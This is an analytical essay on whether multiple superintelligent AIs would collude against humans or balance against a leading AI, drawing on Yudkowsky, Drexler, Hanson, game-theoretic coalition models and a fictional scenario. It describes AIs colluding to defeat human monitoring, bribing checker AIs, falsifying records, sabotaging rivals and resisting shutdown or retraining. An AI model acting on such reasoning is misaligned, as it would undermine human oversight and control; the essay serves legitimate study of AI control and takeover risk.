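If similar AIs tend to make the same choices, a world of varied AIs might be less likely to act as one. *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (King's College London, 2026) summarises an argument by researchers at the university that nobody can perfectly control or predict a sufficiently general AI. They recommend deliberately encouraging an ecosystem of AIs with different goals and values, in which the others can push back when one begins to cause harm.

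To test the idea, researchers gave AI systems different roles, such as putting human welfare or the environment first, and tried to push them towards extreme positions on ethical questions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but the same resistance made them harder to correct if they had already gone wrong. Open-source models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views, so the group was less likely to converge on a single opinion.

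An AI with bad aims could also win the others over if they are easy to influence. The experiment was about opinions expressed in conversation, and changing an AI's opinion is very different from stopping one that is gaining control of factories or weapons. The proposal also starts with an ecosystem in which no system is allowed to dominate, so it gives a reason to want a multipolar world but does not show that one would last.

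## Whether AIs would combine against humans

People in a world with several superintelligences might hope to stay safe by playing them off against one another. They could, for instance, have one AI check another's work or reward any AI that exposed a plot. AIs with different goals would have no loyalty to each other, so some might take the reward. This strategy would fail if the AIs formed an effective singleton, keeping their own goals but acting as one towards humanity.

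### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argues in point 34 of his 2022 list that humans cannot take part in agreements between superintelligences. Each AI would cooperate because it had concluded from the others' code that they would cooperate too. People can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they would not know which promises to believe. The AIs would therefore reach agreements without humans, and could do so even if their goals had nothing in common, as long as each AI gained.

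Yudkowsky later added that people who understood AIs well enough to join such a deal would not need several AIs. They could bargain with a single AI, or build one they knew would cooperate.

Point 35 concerns schemes that set AIs against each other. Suppose one AI designs a new technology and another, with a different goal, checks the design for hidden dangers. The designer can commit to sharing its gains with any checker that approves the design. A checker that can verify this commitment may do better by approving the design than by reporting its dangers. The human supervisors cannot make an equally believable offer. However, as the theory of code-reading programs showed, being able to verify promises makes such deals possible but doesn't guarantee that the parties will agree on how to divide the gains.

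Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora, once asked Yudkowsky why a balance of power between AIs could not keep the law in force. Yudkowsky answered that there would be a balance of power among them, "but not with us in it". D'Angelo compared the AIs to lawyers. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any client, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers could not casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo thought they wouldn't want to even if they could. Yudkowsky agreed, but said nobody had solved the problem of building an AI with such scruples.

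D'Angelo also doubted that AIs would bother to kill everyone. He said he might kill an ant that got into his house, but he would not waste time on all the ants outside. If humans can't verify what AIs promise, the AIs may leave them out of their agreements, but whether the AIs would then attack them depends on what the AIs want and how much people get in their way.

### Ruthenis's version

Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI risk, finds Yudkowsky's reasoning plausible but thinks the conclusion does not need it, because powerful groups that hate each other often exploit weaker ones together. His examples are oligarchs who fear one another but jointly exploit a country's poor, and colonisers who worked together to enslave native tribes although their countries had often been at war.

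His explanation is that the powerful can communicate with each other faster and more precisely than they can with the weak. He imagines a tribe visited by two industrial nations that are old enemies. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. That nation takes the offer seriously, but its diplomats meet their rivals many times before they next meet the tribe. At one meeting they hint at the offer to win a minor argument. The rivals grow suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work, and then they make a better offer. In the end the two nations, though they feel no loyalty to each other, settle at the tribe's expense because the tribe was absent from most of the bargaining.

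One critic objected that colonial powers mostly raced and fought each other and cooperated very little. The Cherokee also fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and the critic thought each people's choice of allies probably mattered. Ruthenis asked in reply how often colonised peoples had ended up better off by playing both sides. The two points are compatible, because rivalry between strong powers can improve the terms a weak party gets and still leave it far worse off than before those powers arrived.

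The argument also assumes that humans have little to offer that AIs cannot get from each other. If people still controlled the power supply of every data centre, for example, the AIs would have good reason to negotiate with them, even if the talks were slow. People could also have AIs negotiate for them at full speed, but they would have to trust those AIs.

### Drexler's conditions for collusion

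The engineer Eric Drexler answers that whether AIs collude depends on how people set them up. He made this case in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, reopened it for debate in 2022 and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He lists six conditions that make collusion easier, along with their opposites, and claims that designers have practical reasons to choose the opposites anyway:

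| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | What designers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs | Have several systems propose competing answers |
| The plot survives some defectors | One defector can ruin it | Add varied critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| AIs with similar histories and aims | Diverse AIs, some with opposing aims | Give proposers and critics conflicting objectives |
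| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | Connect only the systems that need to exchange information |
| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions, hard to observe | Use fixed models that remember nothing from earlier problems |
| Common knowledge of all this | No shared knowledge of the situation | Tell each system only what its task requires |

A simple calculation shows how these conditions work together. Suppose 20 critics examine a dangerous plan, each would join a plot with a probability of 95 per cent, and one honest report is enough to stop it. If their choices are independent, the chance that all 20 join is

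$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

and with 100 critics it is below 1 per cent. But if the critics are copies that always choose alike, the chance is 95 per cent however many there are.

Diversity among the AIs is therefore essential, and copies of one model don't provide it. Anderson describes a recent incident suggesting that when one copy of a model goes wrong during a task, others are likely to follow. He recommends always using a different model to monitor a group of AIs, ideally one from a different family. Even that may not be enough, because language models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

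Drexler accepts that copies need special care and would count many copies as a single source of information. He suggests several other obstacles to a plot. Copies that cannot communicate can't coordinate on anything they learned separately, and without a shared clock they can't time their actions. An auditor could also restart a copy from a saved state and test it repeatedly, which would make some kinds of deception very risky.

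One reader objected to the claim that larger numbers of AIs would find it harder to collude, arguing that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder. Both can be right, because the effect of group size depends on how many conspirators a plot needs. A larger group makes it easier to recruit, say, ten accomplices but harder to keep everyone silent. Large numbers of AIs are therefore a safeguard only where a single defector can stop the plot.

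Limits on communication can also fail when AIs deal with each other repeatedly. In the pricing experiment described earlier, copies of Claude that had lost their private channel kept prices high by watching a public list. Drexler's conditions would rule this out by giving each system a single decision and no view of the others' choices. Much ordinary software already works similarly, answering one request and then forgetting it. A superintelligence in this position might not know who had asked, whether anyone was watching, or what it had done a moment before. But companies increasingly want AIs that remember and carry out long projects, so they have reason to give up some of these safeguards.

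### The burden of proof

In the 2022 debate, Yudkowsky thought it showed "a certain hubris" for people to expect to make 20 far more intelligent entities betray each other when they would all do better by cooperating. He thought the AIs would find a way around even carefully arranged incentives.

Drexler did not consider this an argument. Christiano observed in 2015 that worries about collusion were leading people to dismiss many otherwise promising ways to control AI. Drexler thought people would need something like a theorem to dismiss a whole class of solutions. He claimed only that some arrangements of AIs would not collude, so examples of arrangements that would collude did not refute him.

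Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof. He agreed that there must be some possible set of 20 superintelligences in which one would betray the rest, and some set that would cooperate with humanity. He thought the harder question was which kinds of mind people could produce with present training methods.

Drexler's standard is a fair test of the claim that collusion is inevitable. It is less useful to a developer choosing between safety plans, because the developer needs to know how likely a particular arrangement is to hold. One participant made this point by calling collusion between copies "reasonably likely" and saying there was no known way to prevent it.

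The two then discussed which systems Drexler's proposal covers. Yudkowsky could believe that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked what people would do with them before somebody built a stronger AI, perhaps six months later. Drexler answered that systems Yudkowsky would call weak could still be superb at limited tasks such as engineering, planning and simulated attacks. People could use them to build strong defences first, so that whatever stronger AIs then planned would have little effect. Another participant doubted that careful developers would build these defences before less careful ones built a more general system. Yudkowsky preferred one AI that thought only about a single engineering problem to a group of AIs watching each other, because the watchers would have to be good at thinking about minds and deception.

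Drexler's safeguards also depend on somebody designing the whole arrangement. Rival superintelligences belonging to different companies and governments would deal with each other repeatedly, observe each other's actions and communicate as they pleased. They might still be numerous and diverse, but nobody could impose the other conditions on them.

In AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the American government has two companies' AIs examine each other for hidden goals, using isolated copies so that they can't collude. One AI correctly concludes that the other is hostile. The hostile AI has altered its own records, and it casts suspicion on its examiner. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, but the government shuts down the hostile AI because it is more likely than not to be dangerous. By then, a stolen copy of that AI has already formed the alliance described earlier with a Chinese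 AI. Isolation prevents collusion during the test, but the AIs can still make alliances outside it. The scenario is fiction, so it illustrates the problem without showing how likely it is.

### Whether the conflict is zero-sum

One of Yudkowsky's critics argued that AIs with far-reaching goals have no more reason to cooperate with each other than with us. He said that two AIs that want to rebuild the galaxy in different ways are in a zero-sum conflict, and that any alliance between them would last only until one could overpower the other.

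Another participant replied that the conflict is not zero-sum. Suppose each AI cares only about whether it ends up in control:

| Outcome | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rules | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B rules | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a zero-sum game the total would be the same in every row. Here, if humans are about to turn both AIs off, each expects 0. If the AIs instead defeat the humans together and toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5, so both gain by allying. They would have no such reason only if their goals were exact opposites, so that A counted B's victory as a loss of 1. The coin toss would then be worth

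$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$$

to each of them, which is no better than being turned off.

The critic answered that "neither rules" means that humans rule. Humans are a third player, and once their payoff has its own column, every row totals 1. A and B can gain by allying against the humans, but A and the humans can also gain by allying against B. He saw no reason to expect one alliance more than another.

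His opponents pointed out that the total could still vary, because a war might destroy resources or kill everyone. An AI that valued each additional share less than the last would also prefer a peaceful split. With the square-root utility function used earlier, a guaranteed half of the resources has a utility of about 0.71, while an even chance of getting everything has an expected utility of only 0.5. The critic thought the losses from a war over Earth would be tiny compared with the galaxy's resources. If so, AIs that value resources in proportion to their amount would gain little from peace, though the square-root AIs would still gain a lot.

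Treating humans as a third player does not make them safe. Suppose two AIs, A and B, each have a strength of 40, humans have 20, and the stronger side always wins. If A and B defeat the humans together, A then faces an equal rival. If A and the humans defeat B, A then faces an opponent half its strength and wins everything. A would therefore prefer the humans as allies because they would be easier to betray. People who foresaw this would want a guarantee against betrayal before joining A, and they would have to be able to tell whether it was genuine, which returns to Yudkowsky's original point about who can verify what.

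The critic argued, more hopefully, that 20 different AIs are unlikely to all be completely indifferent to people. Those that cared somewhat about human welfare might find each other by proving facts about their goals, and form a coalition against the rest. Their flaws might even cancel out. If two AIs wanted to preserve humans, but one wanted to remove their capacity for pleasure and the other wanted to increase it, the natural compromise would be to preserve people as they are.

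He compared this coalition to the Allies in the Second World War, and thought the democracies among them had more in common than the Axis powers did. Another participant objected that the Soviet Union did the most to win the war in Europe and was not a democracy. The critic conceded that the Soviet Union had first sided with the Axis. The comparison suggests that shared values help hold an alliance together, but that a common enemy may matter more.

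A coalition of partly aligned AIs would also have to be strong enough to win, and if every developer's training methods had the same flaw, there might be no partly aligned AIs to form one. Even if it won, humans would not regain control. The critic gave little weight to a future in which humans ran their civilisation with AIs as servants. He hoped that humanity would survive with some share of power, which would depend on how well aligned the winners were.

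### Law shared with machines

Hanson argued in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that people might not need AIs to care about them if the AIs obeyed a law that protected everyone. Someone choosing a country to retire to, he wrote, would look for low prices, pleasant company and neighbours who respected property, rather than study surveys of its citizens' values. He expected humans to eventually be in a similar position, with few skills to offer far more capable machines. If the machines kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, human savings could pay for a comfortable retirement. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he added that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who differ greatly, because people can know what behaviour to expect of each other without sharing values.

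Grace at first found this implausible but changed her mind, and she explained why in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She described law as a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone others try to dominate. A member who wanted to rob a weak minority would face two obstacles that don't depend on human kindness. The member would have to recruit a majority in secret, and anyone approached could report the plot. Success would also set a precedent, so members of the winning majority might be in the next minority to lose everything.

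We can estimate how much protection the precedent gives. Suppose several AIs own equal amounts, and humans own a fraction $h$ of all wealth. If the AIs take it and divide it equally, each AI's wealth grows by a factor of $1/(1-h)$. If this precedent adds a probability $r$ that the AI will later lose everything, robbing the humans pays only when

$$\frac{1-r}{1-h} > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r < h$$

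An added risk of just over 1 per cent is enough to deter the AIs if humans own 1 per cent of all wealth, but it must be more than 50 per cent if humans own half. So the law would protect a small human share much better than a large one, at least from AIs that value wealth in proportion to its amount.

Grace pointed out that a clear line between humans and machines could remove this protection. If everybody expected the law to fail only between humans and machines, robbing humans would set no precedent for robbing an AI, and $r$ would be close to zero. She therefore recommended a wide variety of machines and human–machine combinations, trade and friendship between humans and machines, and a single body of law for both.

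Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AIs would have no trouble respecting one another's property while taking from humans. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that he will steal from his neighbours. They also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to its mice and require the human residents to obey them. Few people would expect that arrangement to last, even though nobody could say exactly how it would end. They concede that several superintelligences may not arise, since one might dominate the rest.

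Dai's objection, described earlier, goes further, since AIs able to merge would not need law even among themselves. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, he added that a comfortable retirement would be a poor result even if Hanson were right, since most of what the universe could offer would still be wasted. One of his supporters imagined a Native American giving his people the disastrous advice to sign treaties and rely on whatever law the European nations used among themselves.

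Some AIs that cannot merge might still want law. But *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (University of Oxford, 2024), a lecture abstract, gives another reason to doubt that they would value it as we do. People rely on rules partly because they have limited memories, show favouritism and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without these weaknesses would need rules less.

In a discussion of Yudkowsky's list, one reader suggested that slow progress would help, because each generation of AIs would start out under existing law and might keep following it out of habit and mutual expectation. The reply was that once the AIs' combined power exceeded humanity's, they could negotiate a new legal code to take effect when the humans were gone. This is more plausible for a few AIs that trust each other than for millions in a complex economy, who would face the obstacles Grace described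 if they tried to rewrite the law in secret.

### Why bargains between humans and AIs may fail

Humans and AIs could also try to settle their conflicts by direct agreement. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applied Fearon's bargaining model to such agreements and found several reasons they might fail. He considered AIs of roughly human-level power and excluded much stronger ones, because bargaining models hardly apply when one side can easily crush the other.

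The two sides may disagree about who would win. AIs' test scores do not translate into odds of victory, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. Many people may assume that AIs will always be obedient tools, and so put humanity's chance of winning at 100 per cent. If war would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 100 units, they would demand at least 80 units for peace. That would leave at most 20 for the AIs, who would accept this only if they put their own chance of winning at 25 per cent or less.

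The commitment problem would arise too, because AIs are likely to grow stronger. Goldstein adds that some of the most important disputes would be about power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AIs and being allowed to improve themselves would strengthen them, so a compromise on either would change the terms of every later bargain.

Goldstein also thought that a war, once begun, would be hard to limit. He represented the choice between limited and total war with this game, in which the first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff:

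| | Humans fight a limited war | Humans fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs fight a limited war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| **AIs fight a total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both show restraint, but restraint is the better choice for either side only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies often gain that confidence by relying on limits that both recognise, such as coastlines, the ban on poison gas, or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

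Goldstein's remedies include better measuring what AIs can do, limiting how fast they improve, and giving them their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also suggests keeping AI designs varied to make it harder for AIs to act together, which is close to Drexler's view.

Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that present law traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering the other first. Salib explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), that an AI is legally its developer's property and is worth more to the developer the more closely it follows the developer's wishes. The developer therefore has a reason to turn off an AI with different goals, and the AI has a reason to resist. As a remedy, they proposed letting AIs own property, make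 contracts and sue, so that both sides could gain more from a long series of small trades than from a war.

This remedy works only while people have something to sell, and it also gives AIs resources they can use to deal with one another. Several of the failures Goldstein describes would be less serious between two AIs, which might analyse evidence in similar ways and have their own data centres to protect. If so, AIs could find it easier to make peace with each other than with people, even without reading each other's code. Sudden shifts in power would still divide them, since one AI's leap in ability would threaten its rivals as much as it would threaten humanity.

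### What each side has to assume

For AIs to combine against humans, they must be able to make deals with each other that people can't join, either because they can verify each other's promises or because they negotiate much faster. It must also be true that no AI powerful enough to matter cares about people enough to break with the others. Finally, humans must have something that gives AIs a reason to combine, such as the power to turn them off or property worth taking. If people had nothing like this, the AIs could ignore them and would need no alliance.

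Those who expect humans to benefit from rivalry between AIs can rely on any of three assumptions. Drexler assumes that developers can control how AIs interact for long enough to build lasting defences. Hanson assumes that AIs will depend on law among themselves and find it hard to exclude humans from it. Those who hope for a friendly coalition assume that some AIs will care about people and be strong enough to prevail. *The Polarity Problem* suggests that people are less likely to lose all power in a world of several superintelligences than in a world with only one, but this advantage would be small if all three assumptions failed.

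Drexler's assumption is the most plausible of the three while AIs still depend on human-run computers, but it becomes less plausible as they gain independence. Hanson's assumption might hold for longer, but only if merging and mutual inspection remain difficult. Even if AIs did form a coalition against humanity, it might not last. Once humans were no longer a threat, the AIs would have one less reason to stay together, and the others might worry most about the strongest AI.

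## Why weaker powers might combine against the strongest

A leader has to overcome all its rivals to win by conquest or by growth, and they may resist it together. In January 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that an AI able to defeat any single rival might still lose to several of them together, and that capable rivals would see the danger early and combine. This is the main objection to the view that a multipolar world would collapse into a singleton, because the further a leader pulls ahead, the more reason the others have to stop it.

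### Strategy games

Millidge draws a comparison with games such as *Civilization*, in which players build empires. A larger empire has more people, more science and more soldiers, which it can use to take more land. Against computer-controlled opponents, a player who gets ahead usually stays ahead and spends a long time defeating the weaker empires that remain. Designers try to prevent this by penalising size, for example with rising maintenance costs.

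In games between people, by contrast, the players begin to form alliances against whoever is strongest or most aggressive after some early wars. Over many rounds of diplomacy, these alliances tend to settle into two blocs of almost equal strength, which then fight each other indefinitely. Millidge thinks this happens because people, unlike the computer opponents, understand how a small lead compounds.

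He expected superintelligences to behave like the human players. If several appeared at about the same time and none quickly gained a decisive advantage, he thought a singleton very unlikely in the medium term. If growth also slowed as the AIs became larger, the balance could last indefinitely.

Millidge acknowledged that games exaggerate how readily weaker powers combine against the strongest, because players care only about winning and can talk to each other instantly, which past empires could not. Superintelligences could also talk quickly, but one that wants resources for some other purpose might accept a generous offer from the leader, which a player who only wants to win would refuse.

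### Balancing among states

Political scientists call it *balancing* when weaker powers combine to check the strongest. Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known account in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no common ruler to protect them, so each must secure its own survival by building up its strength or finding allies. A state that accumulates too much power therefore provokes opposition, whatever its rivals' ideologies. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994) quotes Waltz as writing that "success leads to failure" in international politics.

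Superintelligences that had escaped human control would have no common ruler either. Waltz's reasoning would apply to them if they wanted to survive, even if their minds were nothing like ours.

Waltz's theory does not guarantee that the weaker powers will act in time. John Mearsheimer points out in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that Waltz allowed that states can behave recklessly, which should make the world more competitive than the theory describes. Mearsheimer concludes that the theory is better at explaining how the world should work than how it does. Superintelligences might fit the theory better than governments do, since they would be less likely to misjudge their own interests.

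### Coalitions that survive their own victory

Allies who defeat a leader may then turn on each other, and a weak power that expects this has little reason to join them. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each member of a group has a fixed amount of power and cannot make binding promises. Any coalition with more than half of the total power can permanently remove everyone else, and the survivors divide the prize in proportion to their power.

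A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no subgroup is both able and willing to throw out the rest once the coalition has won. A subgroup may be able but unwilling, because some of its members would be the next to go. Three examples show how this works:

| Powers | Who survives | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three | Any pair could win, but its stronger member would then remove the weaker, so the weaker refuses to join. |
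| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | Together they have 12 of the 22 units, and once the 10 has gone they are in the stable position above. |
| 2, 2, 5 | 5 | It has more than half of all power, so no coalition can stop it. |

In the second example, the power with strength 10 loses because it is too strong to be a safe ally. It could win with any one of the others, but it would then eliminate that ally.

Not every weak power survives in the model. If there are five AIs of nearly equal strength, any three have a majority. A group of three is stable, so three of them will remove the other two, leaving a multipolar world of three AIs.

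Growth can destroy the balance. Suppose the strongest power in the first example, which starts at 5, gains 10 per cent on the others each period. Its power rises to 5.5, 6.05, 6.66 and then 7.32. The other two, at 3 and 4, have 7 between them, so in the fourth period the strongest has more than half of all power and can rule alone. Together they could stop it in any of the first three periods. But the weakest expects the middle power to turn on it afterwards, so it gains nothing by joining, and the strongest wins. The commitment problem that can cause wars can therefore also prevent alliances. Shirkey and Savic (2017) treat balancing as a commitment problem.

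The 4 could solve this problem by giving half a unit of its power to the 3. Each would then have 3.5, and neither could remove the other, so they could safely combine against the 5. But they could have done the same at the start, when the 5 was not growing and threatened nobody, so the original balance holds only if power cannot be transferred.

### Buying off an attacker

Niou, Ordeshook and Rose allowed for such transfers in their 1989 book *The Balance of Power*. They distinguished two kinds of stability. A system has *system stability* if no state is in danger of losing its sovereignty. It has *resource stability* if the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others.

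With the same three powers, a system can have the first kind of stability without the second. Suppose the 3 and the 4 threaten to attack the 5 and divide what it owns. The 5 can offer two units to the 4, which changes the distribution from 3, 4 and 5 to 3, 6 and 3. The former 4 now has exactly half of all resources, so if the other two stand together, neither side can defeat the other.

It could not have gained more by attacking. If it and the power with 3 had conquered everything, the power with 3 would have refused to let it take more than half, because it could then have destroyed the power with 3. The power with 5 survives, but it is no longer the strongest.

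Even the state with 10 units in the four-power example could save itself this way, by giving six to the state with 5. The four would then hold 3, 4, 11 and 4 units, so one state would again hold exactly half. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, the others remove a power that has grown too strong, whereas here that power can survive by giving away resources and becoming an ordinary one. It does not come to rule in either model. But according to the book's chapter on *Resource stability and the balance of power*, disputes over resources can also upset a system and lead to conflict.

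Other models give similar results. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, assumed that nothing outside the game enforces agreements and found at least one world in which a balance of power keeps every state sovereign, though they compared that world to the frictionless planes of elementary physics. Wagner's 1986 article *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* shows that systems of two to five powers competing for a fixed total can be stable, and that conflict promotes stability.

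Niou and Ordeshook assumed that states compete for a single resource, which they can divide as finely as they like and also use to fight. Chips and power stations roughly fit this assumption. Knowledge does not, because an AI that gives a rival its best algorithm still has the algorithm. A threatened leader could persuade one attacker to back down by giving it a secret, and keep all its own hardware, but it would permanently lose part of its lead over that attacker.

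### Growth against alliance-building

A coalition has to form before the leader outgrows it. Take five AIs, one with a strength of 1.2 and four with a strength of 1, and let the leader gain 10 per cent on the others every month. The number of rivals needed to outmatch it rises as follows:

| Month | Leader's strength | Rivals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 2 of the 4 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 3 of the 4 |
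| 10 | 3.1 | All 4 |
| 13 | 4.1 | No coalition is strong enough |

If the leader gained 10 per cent a day, its rivals would have 13 days to act against it. The AIs might agree on terms within minutes, but they would need longer to move equipment, prepare an attack, or persuade the people who still controlled their computers. They would probably have enough time if the leader's growth depended on building factories, but they might not if it came from a sudden burst of self-improvement.

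The allies could oppose the leader without fighting, by refusing to trade with it or by pooling their discoveries. Pooling discoveries suits a coalition particularly well because all four AIs can use the same discovery at once, whereas they would have to divide a stock of chips.

Even with plenty of time, each rival would prefer to let the others oppose the leader, which political scientists call *buck-passing*. Suppose an alliance needs one more member, and any of several outsiders would be strong enough. An outsider loses 20 units by joining, and every outsider loses 100 if the leader wins. If the outsiders cannot coordinate, each will join only some of the time, and in equilibrium each faces a 20 per cent chance that none of the others joins. With two outsiders, each stays out 20 per cent of the time, so the chance that neither joins is 4 per cent. With ten, each stays out 84 per cent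 of the time, and the chance that nobody joins is about 17 per cent. More potential allies can therefore make an alliance less likely to succeed.

The temptation to pass the buck disappears once the coalition needs every rival, as it does from month 10 in the table, because any AI that stays out then guarantees the leader's victory. But by that stage the leader can defeat the coalition by winning over just one of the four. The alliance is safest early on, when it can succeed without every rival, though that is also when buck-passing is most tempting.

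States can also make the opposite mistake. *Chain gangs and passed bucks* (1990) describes *chain-ganging*, in which states follow a reckless ally into war because its defeat would endanger them too. Which mistake they make depends partly on whether they believe attack or defence has the advantage. When they favour defence, they expect the victim to hold out, so they leave it to fight alone. When they favour attack, they join the war because they fear the victim would fall quickly and leave them exposed.

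Powerful weapons help the coalition as well as the leader, because the coalition has only one target to disable. If each of five allies has an independent 20 per cent chance of disabling the leader, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent. But whoever strikes first has the advantage, so a leader that can attack within days, before anyone has identified it as the leader, may never face a coalition.

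### Secrecy

Rivals cannot balance against a lead they do not know about. If the four AIs in the table discovered the leader's growth only in month 10, an alliance would already need all four of them. Waltz (2000) noted that competition among many powers is more complicated than competition between two, partly because the powers are less sure of each other's strength. AIs would be harder to assess than armies, since a better algorithm can be invisible from outside.

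Millidge suggested that a leader might also break into its rivals' computers and introduce small errors into their code or training. The rivals would then fall behind without knowing that they had an enemy.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, uncertainty about who was ahead made a surprise attack less likely. But it also makes balancing harder, because a leader that grows quietly has more time to pass the point where the others can stop it. Inspections that revealed every AI's strength would help a coalition to form, but the leader would also learn that it could win if it acted at once.

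### Siding with the strongest

Weaker powers might instead side with the leader, which political scientists call *bandwagoning*. Stephen Walt, whose work Schweller summarises, held that states usually balance against threats rather than power alone. He judged a threat by a state's total strength, how close it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive it seems. On this view, a leading AI might avoid opposition for a long time by appearing harmless. Distance would give its rivals very little protection, since a cyberattack can reach any connected computer.

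Schweller argued that Walt had defined bandwagoning too narrowly, as giving in to a threat. In Schweller's view, states balance to keep what they have and bandwagon to get more. A state can therefore join the strongest side without fearing it, hoping to share the spoils while others do most of the fighting. By the same reasoning, an AI with modest wants that were already satisfied would tend to balance against the leader, while an AI that wanted as many resources as possible might join it.

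Other political scientists in Schweller's survey argue that a weak government may side with a dangerous foreign power because it fears its domestic enemies more. An AI whose developer was about to retrain it might accept protection from the leading AI for a similar reason, even if it expected that AI to treat it badly later.

In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, nobody joins the strongest player, which holds 10 of the 22 units of power, because it would betray any partner. The result would change if it could bind itself to a promise. It could then offer the player with 3 units 30 per cent of the prize, more than the 25 per cent that player can expect from the balancing coalition. Together they would have 13 units, which is enough to win. Tools that make AIs' promises believable would therefore help the strongest AI recruit allies, as well as helping its opponents combine against it.

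The power with strength 3 would also have to get a binding promise early. A leader that needs one more ally will make large concessions to get one, but once the leader has more than half of all power, it has no reason to make any.

### Davidson's regress

Grace thought that fear of setting a precedent might protect humans under a shared law. The same fear might also restrain an economic majority. Davidson describes this worry in Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world. If 100 people each control an equal share of the economy, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody form the first bloc.

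Davidson gave several reasons why they might take it anyway. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might use AI to make binding commitments never to split again. Members of a bloc might share an ideology, such as liberal democracy, and not expect any smaller group to find a cause to unite it against the rest. Or the bloc might be one country, whose government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. He found the last two most convincing. A superintelligence that controlled a majority through loyal copies of itself would be in much the same position as that government.

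The fear is also less likely to deter an AI that is indifferent to risk, meaning that it values resources in proportion to their amount. Such an AI would join the 51 even if it was certain that the exclusions would continue until one power had everything. If each member is equally likely to be that power, joining brings a 1 in 51 chance of the whole economy, which is worth about 2 per cent of it on average. Staying in the original arrangement would give the AI only 1 per cent.

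An AI with the square-root utility function used earlier would be more careful. Its present share has a utility of 0.1. Joining the 51 is worth 0.14 if there are no further exclusions, almost exactly 0.1 if there is one more round, and only 0.02 if they continue until one power is left. It should join only if it expects the exclusions to stop quickly.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model shows where eliminations might stop. If the powers are nearly equal but never exactly so, a pair is unstable because the slightly stronger member can remove the other. Three are stable, as in the first example. Any group of four, five or six contains a stable trio with a majority of the power, which can remove the others. In a group of seven, a trio has less than half of the power, so all seven stay. The same reasoning gives stable sizes of 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63.

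Among 100 such powers, a bloc of 51 would not form, because 31 of its members could later remove the other 20, who would therefore refuse to join. The smallest stable majority has 63 members. Fear of being removed later therefore protects 12 more powers than Davidson's first step would, but the other 37 still lose everything.

### Balancing or merging

To combine against a leader, weaker AIs must cooperate with rivals that have different goals. If they can do that well enough to stop the leader, they may also be able to merge or sign a permanent treaty, which would itself produce a singleton.

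If every promise in the four-power example is binding, the 10 can win the 3 away from the balancing coalition by offering it 30 per cent of the prize. The 4 and the 5, which would otherwise get nothing, can then offer the 3 as much as 40 per cent and divide the remaining 60 between them. The 10 can reply with an offer to the 4. The bidding could go on indefinitely, because however the four divide the prize, some group strong enough to win could give all its own members more. The powers could stop it by jointly binding themselves to one division that nobody may reopen. Without binding promises, the smaller powers in this example have no reliable offer to draw them into the leader's camp, so they stay out of it and outlast the leader.

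There may still be a level of ability at which AIs can ally against a stronger power but cannot merge. Allies against a common threat have to agree only on what to do about it, and while it lasts, each has a selfish reason not to betray the others. They can keep their own goals, weapons and secrets, and leave the alliance afterwards. A merger requires much more, because the parties must settle all their future disagreements in advance and then give up the means to back out. Human states have often formed alliances but have rarely merged. If Barnett is right that coordination will improve gradually, AIs could spend a long time at this intermediate level.

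The outcome also depends on how the allies come to trust one another. If they build a joint enforcer to stop any of them from turning on the rest, and the alliance then defeats the leader, the enforcer will have no rival left and will itself be the singleton the alliance formed to prevent. An alliance that relied only on mutual need would be weaker, but it would leave several independent powers in place.

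Millidge raised the possibility that AIs stuck in a balance of power might cooperate to escape it. Most games allow only one winner, but real AIs could agree to share the universe according to their relative power on Earth, which he called an obvious solution. This has some theoretical support when there are two sides. In Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, which models two states bargaining over changes to the status quo, war is least likely when the division of benefits already matches the division of power.

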